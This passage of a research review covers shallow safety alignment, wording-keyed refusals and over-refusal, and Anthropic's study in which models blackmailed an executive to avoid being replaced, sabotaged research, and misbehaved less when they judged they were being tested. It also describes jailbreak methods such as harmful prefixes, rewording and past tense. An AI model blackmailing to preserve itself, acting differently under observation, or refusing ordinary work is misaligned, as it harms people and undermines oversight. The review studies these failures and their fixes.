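where π_θ is the model in training and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). As the new model raises a token's probability above the aligned model's, the pressure to raise it further fades. The larger β_t is, the sooner this happens. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones, so the opening could hardly move but the rest of the reply could adapt.

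Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the new loss, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the new one. Mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning was lower with the new loss, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Constraining five positions preserved nearly all of the refusals, which is good evidence that the refusals depended on those positions.

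### Refusals fade with depth, but recognition of harm does not

Recovery training has limits. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B on replies that already contained 500 harmful tokens, five times the maximum in Qi and colleagues' recipe. The model refused to continue only about half the time. The effect was also easy to undo, since 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions reduced the model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

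Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that models still detect the harm at this depth. They asked the model whether its own reply was harmful. They also took the marker that chat software puts before each assistant turn and inserted it in the middle of a harmful reply, as though a new turn were starting. The model often refused at that point. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at the inserted marker. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens, as ranges over four sets of requests.

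| Condition | Harmful replies refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model continues its reply | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery-trained model continues its reply | 47–61% |
| Ordinary model continues after an inserted turn marker | 79–94% |
| Ordinary model judges its reply when asked | 95–99% |
| Classifier reads activations at the marker | 99.7–100% |

The classifier remained almost perfect up to 2,500 tokens into a reply, so the information was available throughout the reply. It flagged fewer than 2% of harmless requests on every test for this model. A classifier that read the activations at the latest ordinary token instead of at the marker was less accurate.

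This is a clear case of knowledge generalizing further than behavior, with depth in the reply as the distribution shift. With 500 harmful tokens already in its reply, the model can nearly always tell when asked that the reply is harmful, but it almost never stops on its own. The effect of the marker suggests that the model learned to refuse directly after it, where refusals appeared in training.

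The comparison has limits. Asking a model whether its reply is harmful gives it a hint, and 500 tokens of harmful instructions are easier to recognize as harmful than a request whose harm depends on context. These were also chat models, so some of their ability to recognize harm may come from safety training rather than pretraining.

### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out their thinking before they reply, which could let them reconsider. This also makes "the first few tokens" ambiguous, because the phrase could mean the start of the thinking or the start of the answer.

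*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) compared reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs with ordinary chat models from the same families, tracking how strongly each model's activations pointed toward refusal. This signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request, but it dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first token of their thinking. That token was usually something like "Okay" or "Alright". Replacing it with a word such as "Safety" reduced harmful replies from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another. Longer safety phrases did not consistently work better.

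But the first token may reflect a decision the model has already made. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse from its activations at the first thinking token. Balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88% across four open reasoning models. The token itself had almost no predictive value. The signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. After the first fifth of the thinking, the outcome rarely changed. Thinking that seemed to waver between refusing and helping usually had no measurable effect on the answer.

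Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a critical position for refusal at the end of a model's thinking. In poorly aligned reasoning models, their measure of the intention to refuse stayed high through most of the thinking, then collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no collapse.

It isn't clear how these findings fit together, especially since Yang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues studied three of the same models. But they measured refusal differently, and a refusal signal could fall at the start, recover during the thinking and fall again at the end. The critical positions all lie at boundaries, either between the request and the thinking or between the thinking and the answer. The turn marker in *Any-Depth Alignment* is also a boundary. Refusal may depend more on these transitions than on the first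 tokens themselves.

Training can also target more than the opening of the output. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models to examine a request's intent before answering. It used separate rewards for the safety assessment in the thinking, the harmlessness of both the thinking and the answer, the consistency between the two, and the usefulness of the answer.

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. In one version, the reinforcement learning reward depends only on whether the decision matches the known nature of the conversation. The divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. It was still concentrated near the start of the output, but the model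 now described the request before deciding how to respond.

On harmful conversations with several turns, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4%. Using the new format without training gave 66.3%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations gave 75.9%, so neither the format nor the data can account for the whole improvement. In a separate version with an external judge, removing the decision line hurt results more than removing the assessment. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another.

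### From positions to situations

Shallow safety alignment concerns how D_k changes with the token position k, while the gap between knowledge and behavior mostly concerns how refusals change with the setting. These could vary independently. A model might refuse harmful requests in every setting but only in its first few tokens, or it might have deep, robust refusals that occur only in chat.

Shallowness could still make a failure in a new setting worse. The model that guesses passwords in a browser, for example, starts with a tool call, where it may produce no verbal refusal, and it has had little practice at stopping after that. A model with deeper safety training might reconsider after the second failed password, but shallowness doesn't explain why the model made the first guess.

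Tests on unfamiliar requests also suggest that many failures begin before the reply does. Zhang and colleagues tested harmful requests reworded to avoid a refusal. One rewording method succeeded against the recovery-trained Gemma 2 in 94% of cases, compared with 92% for the original model. Recovery training did help Llama 2 in the same tests, though it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Yang and colleagues found that a safety token they had trained for the start of the model's thinking worked less well on disguised requests. They suggest that the disguise changes the model's judgment of whether the request is harmful, and that a better opening can't do much to correct it. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is largely predictable by the end of the prompt.

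The results of *ShallowDefend* were also weaker on less familiar conversations. With the rule-based reward, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies in 98.8% of conversations built with the same methods as its training data. It did so in only 58.5% of conversations written by people trying to defeat a model's safeguards, up from 38.0% before training.

Recovery training, the best-supported remedy, also follows from the coverage explanation. Ordinary safety data leave out replies that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Adding such replies helped, though the benefit declined when the harmful opening was much longer than those in the training examples. On this view, refusal training is concentrated in the first few tokens partly because the data don't cover refusals that begin later in a reply.

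To test whether this concentration also explains failures in new settings, researchers could compare D_1 for the same harmful request in chat and in a browser. If D_1 is large in chat but close to zero in the browser, then safety training has barely changed the model's choice of first token there, and teaching the model to recover later in its response would address only part of the problem.

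## Refusals keyed to wording and sentence form

Whether a model opens its reply with a refusal may depend on features of the request that have little to do with harm, such as the word "kill" or the way a question begins. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In one example, a network recognizes cows in most photographs but not a cow on a beach. Most cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so detecting grass worked nearly as well as detecting cows. An image model may also make the opposite error and label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". Testing on more photographs from the same collection would reveal neither problem. The paper adds that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts.

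### A toy refusal dataset

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 example requests to teach a model when to refuse. The 500 harmful requests are paired with refusals, and all happen to contain the phrase "step-by-step instructions". The 500 harmless ones are paired with helpful replies, and none contain the phrase. The model could learn to refuse harmful requests, as intended, or to refuse any request that contains the phrase.

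| | Contains the phrase | Does not contain the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 500 examples. Both rules refuse. | No examples. "Refuse harm" refuses, "refuse the phrase" helps. |
| **Harmless request** | No examples. "Refuse harm" helps, "refuse the phrase" refuses. | 500 examples. Both rules help. |

Another million examples of the same kind would not separate the two rules, which differ only in the two empty cells.

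Two more rules fit equally well, because the model could refuse or comply in each of the two empty cells, which allows four rules in total. The model might refuse only when a request is harmful and contains the phrase, or it might refuse when either is true. A model that follows the "either" rule refuses harmless requests containing the phrase but still refuses every harmful one. Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, therefore doesn't prove that harmful requests in new words will get through. The developer needs examples in both empty cells to rule out all the unintended rules. Without them, the rule the model learns depends on its existing tendencies, which developers can influence beforehand with documents about values.

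Real models seem to refuse based on both content and wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested all four combinations of harmful or harmless content with alarming or neutral wording. Harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167, and alarming wording multiplied them by about 9.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the toy problem in real safety data. They used GPT-4o to make harmful training requests harmless while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then gave refusal training to a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused. This raised its refusal rate on the harmless rewrites from 3.6% to 71.4%, even though most of the weight in training was on helpful replies to harmless requests. When the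 researchers reworded the rewrites to resemble the originals less, the rate fell to 45.4%, as one would expect if the model had partly learned to refuse the wording.

Xue and colleagues reduced refusals of harmless requests by training on harmless examples built from the harmful training requests. They trained one model with about 22,000 general harmless requests and another with 248 of these targeted ones. On one set of ordinary requests, the first model refused 57.2% and the second 21.1%. The second was slightly less safe, complying with 8.0% of harmful requests on one test, compared with 1.4% for the first. This is good evidence against a simple shortage of data, since the small targeted set reduced refusals more than the much larger general one. But the first model also refused 95.8% of grade-school mathematics problems, which share hardly any wording with requests to steal documents,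 so something broader than a few learned phrases must have been involved in those refusals.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Models also learn shortcuts in training unrelated to harm. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. They suspected that models learn to associate a template with a subject area and then rely on the template instead of the sentence's meaning.

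To test this, they took pairs of related names and terms from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation, such as country, occupation or genre. Each relation got its own sentence template, whose wording gave no hint of the relation. A country fact might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", while a genre fact used a different but equally vague construction. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 such examples, then had the models complete facts in the relation's own template and in another relation's template.

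The table shows accuracy in the relation's own template, followed by accuracy in the other template.

| Wording of the template | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
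| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Changing the template (the sequence of parts of speech) cut accuracy roughly in half, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing words with their antonyms hardly affected accuracy as long as the template stayed the same. But replacing them with random words ruined performance, so the models needed a fluent sentence as well as the right template.

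These are knowledge tasks, so shortcuts are not peculiar to values. A model with 13 billion weights almost certainly knew that Paris is in France before this fine-tuning, yet it often failed to give such answers when the sentence had the wrong form. This favors an explanation based on uniform late training over one based on something special about refusals. (Knowledge can fail under rewording without any such fine-tuning, too.)

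The shortcut was unusually useful in this experiment because the wording was deliberately vague, so the template was often the best clue to whether a sentence was about, for example, a person's occupation, birthplace or native language. A model that learned to answer a certain construction with a genre had arguably drawn a correct lesson from the training data. The experiment shows how readily fine-tuning can tie a type of answer to a sentence form, but models might rely less on form when the words also make the question clear.

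Shaib and colleagues ran a similar test on existing models with FlanV2, a public collection of many tasks written in a fixed set of prompt templates. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet sentiment task, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% in familiar templates and 48% in unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both. The researchers caution that they could confirm training on FlanV2 only for OLMo 2. They classed a template as unfamiliar if the model had answered incorrectly with its original wording, so some of the drop results from how they sorted the templates.

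They also found that adding a sentence pattern from a part of the training data that contained no refusals usually made OLMo 2 7B refuse fewer harmful requests. Patterns from another part sometimes made it refuse more.

Pretraining probably leaves less room for such shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a system trained only to tell categories apart can use any feature that separates them. Refusal training is similar, since much of it comes down to choosing between refusing and helping. Pretraining text, by contrast, fills all four cells of the toy table. A model that predicts this text has to continue sentences about killing weeds, killing time and killing people, and each continuation depends on what the sentence means.

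### Harmless requests with alarming words

Over-refusal was easy to find in early chat models. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about private details of fictional characters.

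Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. They suggest that words like "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe requests in Llama 2's safety data, though those data aren't public. A fixed rule about words can't fully explain the refusals, because removing the system prompt changed the refusal rate so much. Llama 2 also often recognized that a question was about a video game and refused anyway.

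*XSTest* includes 200 unsafe questions for contrast, and Llama 2 didn't fully comply with any of them. But the researchers made these by minimally editing the safe ones, for example by asking how to kill a person, so most of them still contain alarming words. These fall in the cell of the toy table where both rules lead to refusal, so a perfect score on them doesn't show which rule the model follows.

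Newer models have mostly learned to handle these questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated for six recent models. Developers may have taught models to weigh meaning, or may only have trained them on this well-known kind of example.

Individual words still have an effect in harder tests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful association. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. The researchers had searched for the most influential word in each prompt, so replacing a typical word would have less effect.

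Zhang and colleagues also appended an unrelated alarming word to 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered. This raised refusals by 10 to 49 points, although the requests were as harmful as before. A safety test would count the new refusals as successes, so the researchers recommend that such tests control for vocabulary.

Over-refusal can also interfere with real work. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. Although the researchers had explained their purpose, the models refused 44% of requests on average, often because they treated the survivors' descriptions as too graphic. A slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker didn't mean it as an insult. But the interviews dealt with disturbing events, so the models may have been reacting to the subject as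 much as to the words.

### Requests that need caution but sound harmless

The other empty cell is for requests that call for caution but have no alarming words. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested six models with requests from a user identified as a teenager. Some requests were about topics such as alcohol or e-cigarettes, and others asked for films or television series. A language model judged whether each reply was suitable for a teenager.

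All six models did worse on the harmless-sounding requests, by between 14.7 and 80 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap. None of its replies on the openly risky topics were unsuitable, but 80% of its film and television replies were, often because it recommended titles with adult ratings. Qwen3.5-27B was also the judge in the main experiment, so it could recognize unsuitable recommendations when asked to check for them, but made them anyway. This resembles the gap between knowledge and behavior in the email example, where the question also contained a hint.

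Misra and colleagues then changed one word in the request, asking for an "explicit" or "naughty" series instead of an "engaging" one. In five of the six models, unsuitable replies fell by 14.7 to 57.3 points, mainly because the models refused more (the change in Claude Haiku 4.5 was not statistically significant). In the sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, unsuitable replies rose by 57.3 to 60 points.

These results are weaker evidence for a shortcut than they first appear. A teenager who asks for an explicit film is making a different request, and a model that fully understood it would also become more cautious. Gemini seems to have given users what they asked for. Recommending an adult-rated film to a teenager of unspecified age also may not always be a failure. The original gap is more informative, because the models had been told the user's age and often ignored it until the request itself sounded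 risky.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

A model that refuses a harmless question might have misjudged it as harmful, or might have recognized it as harmless and refused anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the second happens. They compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that close the user's turn.

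When the model refused a harmless request, its internal representation at the end of the request resembled those of other harmless requests. By the end of the prompt, it resembled those of harmful requests that the model refused. Harmful requests that the model accepted showed the reverse pattern. The model thus seems to represent harmfulness first and its decision to refuse a few tokens later, and the two don't always match.

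Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these activations. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions. Adding either one to a model's activations could make the model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

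The second result is ambiguous. Commenting on the researchers' post about the work, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked what counted as a refusal in this test. The researchers replied that the refusal direction makes a model produce words that mean refusal, which can include "No". An unchanged "No" might therefore come from this effect rather than from an unchanged judgment. The comparison of activations at the two points doesn't depend on this test.

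In the same post, the researchers note that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more uniform. They connect this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. A model might gain detailed knowledge of many harms in pretraining, then learn a fairly general way of declining in post-training that doesn't always follow that knowledge. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also changed their behavior but had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the two directions so that refusals more closely follow the harm a model recognizes.

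But signals that appear to represent harmfulness may also follow surface cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on models' activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on familiar data. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, because the classifiers still labeled most of these prompts harmful. When the researchers also paraphrased the sentences, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% in the cases they reported. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data as the classifiers trained on activations.

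This is a problem for anyone who treats a classifier's accuracy as proof that a model understands harm. It applies less directly to the refused harmless requests that Zhao and colleagues studied. Refused harmless requests usually sound harmful, and if these did too, a signal that followed only wording should have grouped them with the harmful ones.

### Tense and language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that refusals weakened considerably when harmful requests were put in a different tense. Adding such examples to the training data fixed this, but increased over-refusal unless the data also included enough ordinary conversations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast the weakening across tenses with earlier findings that refusals trained in one language carry over to others.

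The contrast counts against the simplest version of the surface-cue explanation. If refusals depended on a list of words, translation should weaken them far more than a change of tense does, because translation replaces nearly every word in a request while a change of tense leaves most of them in place. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but represents past and present differently. On this view, refusals generalize between requests that the model represents similarly, and requests with similar wording can have very different representations. Transfer across languages has limits, since the examples of mismatched generalization in Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* included languages with little training data.

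Tense also changes meaning, since a question about how people once did something can be about history, which a model should often answer. The models may have learned a concept close to harm, such as a request for help with a harmful act the user is planning, and a question about the past doesn't quite fit that concept. This would still be a shortcut, but the incidental feature it relies on would be part of the request's meaning, so training on more varied wording alone wouldn't remove it.

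Refusals keyed to wording can't by themselves explain the email example from the beginning. The user repeats the request in the browser, so a model that refuses those words in chat should refuse them there too. A shortcut could still be responsible if the model had learned to refuse only in contexts that look like a chat. Relying on wording could also matter later in the task, when the request is many steps back and the model is looking at a login page and an empty password field, which contain no alarming words.

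## Claude 4 and blackmail: safety training without tool use

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 leading models access to a fictional company's email and found that nearly all of them would sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It called this agentic misalignment, meaning that a model working as an agent chooses a harmful action nobody requested. Anthropic later traced the problem in its own Claude 4 models to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. The case is often cited as a clear example of a coverage gap, but the results of some experiments on fixing the problem fit that explanation poorly.

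### The blackmail scenario

In the main version, the model plays "Alex", an AI that monitors the company's email and can send messages without human approval. Its system prompt gives it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is moving to a more global focus and that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and install a replacement with different goals. It also learns that Johnson, who is married, is having an affair.

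The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make blackmail seem like the only option. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive was unreachable. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and GPT-4o 15%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

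Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and did it anyway. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called it "risky and unethical". The prompt told these models to think about their next steps but gave no hint that the plan was harmful. A clear rule against using personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% but did not stop the blackmail entirely.

The scenario is contrived, and Anthropic acknowledges that placing the affair right next to the shutdown may have encouraged models to use it by suggesting that it was there to be used. In another experiment, the researchers told Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. A low blackmail rate could therefore mean that a model has better values, or that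 it has recognized the test.

### Three hypotheses about the cause

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behavior. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it. It might have generalized from other parts of training, such as those meant to improve the model's abilities. Or safety training might have left a gap, leaving the model to fall back on its pretraining prior.

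They concluded that the third was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of its safety data were chats without tools. This had worked well enough while people mostly used the models for chat. But a prompt about an AI that finds out it will be shut down resembles the opening of a dramatic story, and pretraining text contains plenty of science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

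A simple formula makes the hypothesis easier to follow, though Kutasov and colleagues don't use one. Let m_trained be the rate at which the safety-trained character misbehaves, and m_prior the rate that pretraining text would lead one to expect from an AI. Let w(s), between 0 and 1, be how strongly a situation s brings out the trained character. Then

misbehavior in s = w(s) · m_trained + (1 − w(s)) · m_prior.

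Suppose m_trained is 1% and m_prior is 80%. In chat, where w is close to 1, the model misbehaves about 1% of the time. If the email scenario lowers w to 0.75, the rate rises to about 21%. Developers could reduce that rate by training in more kinds of situations, which raises w, or by changing the model's prior about how AIs in general behave, which lowers m_prior.

Kutasov and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this account. They changed the name of the AI that Claude Sonnet 4 was playing in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than as "Claude", as we would expect if safety training had attached good behavior to a character with that name. It still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name was only part of the problem. The result also fits the surface-cue explanation, because an AI's name has no bearing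 on whether sabotage is acceptable.

To change the model's expectations, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Anthropic's Constitution. The stories didn't target blackmail or the other tests. The researchers then gave the same ordinary chat training to this model and to one that had not seen the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

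The evidence against the other two hypotheses is uneven. Kutasov and colleagues report in a shorter account of the work that they ran a scaled-down version of post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. Misbehavior fell slightly and soon leveled off. If safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen, so this is good evidence against the first hypothesis.

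It is weaker evidence against the second, because a run focused on alignment data leaves out much of the training that might teach a model to reach its goal by any means. Models from several other companies also resorted to blackmail, which makes an error specific to Anthropic less likely. But those companies also train their models to complete tasks, so all of the models could have learned the same bad lesson.

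### Training on near-copies of the test

The obvious remedy was to train on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected Sonnet 4's responses, used a language model to filter out the unethical ones, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. Its average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

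They got much better results by keeping the same kind of scenario and changing the responses. Sonnet 4 wrote the new responses with extra instructions in its system prompt, such as to oppose deception and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers removed these instructions before training.

The AI rejects the misconduct in both the original and instructed responses, but it explains why at greater length in the instructed ones. In one original response, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a competing system. It discusses boat safety and the competitor's failures at length, then rules out sabotage in a couple of sentences. In an instructed response, an AI that could alter its performance data notes that this would falsify records. It decides to document the problem and object to the unfair measure through proper channels.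 Training on the best set of instructed responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset much less like the test, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. The AI suggests several ways to think about the problem but won't set that limit, because it thinks the grid's operators, executives and perhaps regulators should decide.

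The table shows the average rate of misbehavior on the three tests after training on each dataset.

| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, bad responses removed | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
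| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well on the tests as a dataset 28 times as large and far more similar to them. It also worked better beyond the tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did better overall than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of near-copies.

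Training a model on near-copies of a test can stop it from misbehaving in the test while leaving most of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this risk. Anthropic trained it on scenarios close to the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

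The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. To produce the dataset, Claude drafted and revised each user's question, wrote a reply under instructions to follow the Constitution, then rewrote the reply using the relevant section. Skipping the question revisions made little difference to the misbehavior rate, which was 2%, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

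Sonnet 4 wrote these replies itself, so it could already give careful ethical advice when given the relevant principles. Training got it to act on similar principles without being given them, in situations where it had often ignored them before. This fits the idea that post-training draws out abilities a model already has, but here the effect extended well beyond the format of the training data.

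### Unused tools, documents and stories

Another experiment made ordinary safety training look more like agentic work. Kutasov and colleagues started with reinforcement learning environments (training tasks with automatic scoring) in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts but left the user's message unchanged. The model never needed the tools, and it was still talking to a person. Even so, mixing these versions into training made misbehavior on the tests fall slightly but significantly faster.

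This supports the coverage explanation, since the requests stayed the same and only their surroundings changed. It also fits the idea that the model had learned to refuse only in contexts that look like plain chat. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, and some of the new prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The improvement may therefore have come partly from practice at resisting bad justifications.

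The researchers extended the fictional-story approach to made-up documents about the Constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. In the best case, a large set of these documents together with many positive stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table because these models began from a different point in training and the figure covers only blackmail. Adding more documents kept helping, up to 350 million tokens.

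One set of about 12,000 stories showed characters with good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many were about ordinary conversations with users. Adding the set to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

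They also tested whether documents taught the Constitution better than chat by turning each document into a user's question and an answer containing the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the Constitution more accurately and made up fewer details. The documents' advantage was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that pretraining gets models used to learning facts from documents, whereas unfamiliar answers in a chat may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

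Document training did not fully attach the new values to the model itself. The model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5. Like the name test, this suggests that a model can learn how a character called Claude should behave without always acting as that character.

To check whether later training would erase these gains, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model. The first had only general fine-tuning, mainly on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three trained first on documents about the Constitution and then each on one of three datasets: the same general data, examples of harmless behavior, or answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout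 on both the misbehavior tests and the broader assessment.

This is promising, but harmlessness training rewards the same behavior that the documents were meant to encourage. Long training that rewards only finished tasks would be a harder test of whether the effects persist. Other studies of training on documents before post-training also examine how long the effects last.

### Too little data, the wrong situations or missing reasons

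The original problem could have been too little safety data, data from the wrong kinds of situations, or data that showed good behavior without the reasons for it. Several of these results favor one explanation over another.

A simple shortage of data is the least likely explanation. In the scaled-down run, misbehavior stopped falling early, so more training on existing alignment data would probably not have helped much. Kutasov and colleagues also cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, repeated some of the measurements, and got similar results. Once the data were good, adding more did help, both with near-copies and with documents. But 3 million tokens of good advice reduced misbehavior far more than 30 million tokens of ordinary near-copies.

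The coverage explanation better accounts for why a model trained almost entirely on chat would fail when it had email access and a goal to protect, and the experiment with unused tools supports it directly. But the near-copies covered the right situation almost perfectly, which should have brought w in the formula above close to 1 on the test, and they still reduced misbehavior only to 15%. The advice data contained only chat and was very different from the test scenario, yet it reduced misbehavior to about 1%. Covering the situation was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to fix the problem.

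Changing only the responses in the near-copies reduced misbehavior from 15% to 3%. The coverage explanation can't account for this drop, even if the safety data lacked conflicts between a goal and a rule, rather than tool use, and the advice data supplied them, because the near-copies already contained the same kind of conflict.

That comparison and the 19% rate when the researchers skipped the final rewrite of the advice are the best evidence for the missing-reasons explanation. In both cases, the type of situation stays roughly the same while what the model writes about it changes. An explanation of why sabotage is wrong also applies to many more situations than a decision not to sabotage one competitor, which could explain why the advice carried over so well.

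But the improved responses differed from the filtered near-copies in more than their explanations. The near-copies were Sonnet 4's own responses, and it already behaved well most of the time on the tests. A model learns little from text it would probably have written anyway. The responses written under special instructions were less familiar, and Sonnet 4 may have learned more from them for that reason alone. Rewriting could also have changed the tone of the advice or made it more deferential to human oversight. A stricter test would remove only the explanations from the improved responses.

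The coverage and missing-reasons accounts can both be right. A gap in coverage probably explains why the original safety training failed in the email scenario, while the quality of the reasoning seems to determine how broadly new training generalizes, including to situations the data don't cover. If so, developers don't need an example of every situation in which a model might work, which would be impossible anyway.

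This evidence comes from one company's models, training methods and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other models may respond differently. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. The researchers also lack a full account of the mechanism, so the idea that a model falls back on its pretraining prior is based on its behavior rather than on observations of its internals. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

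### How later Claude models behave

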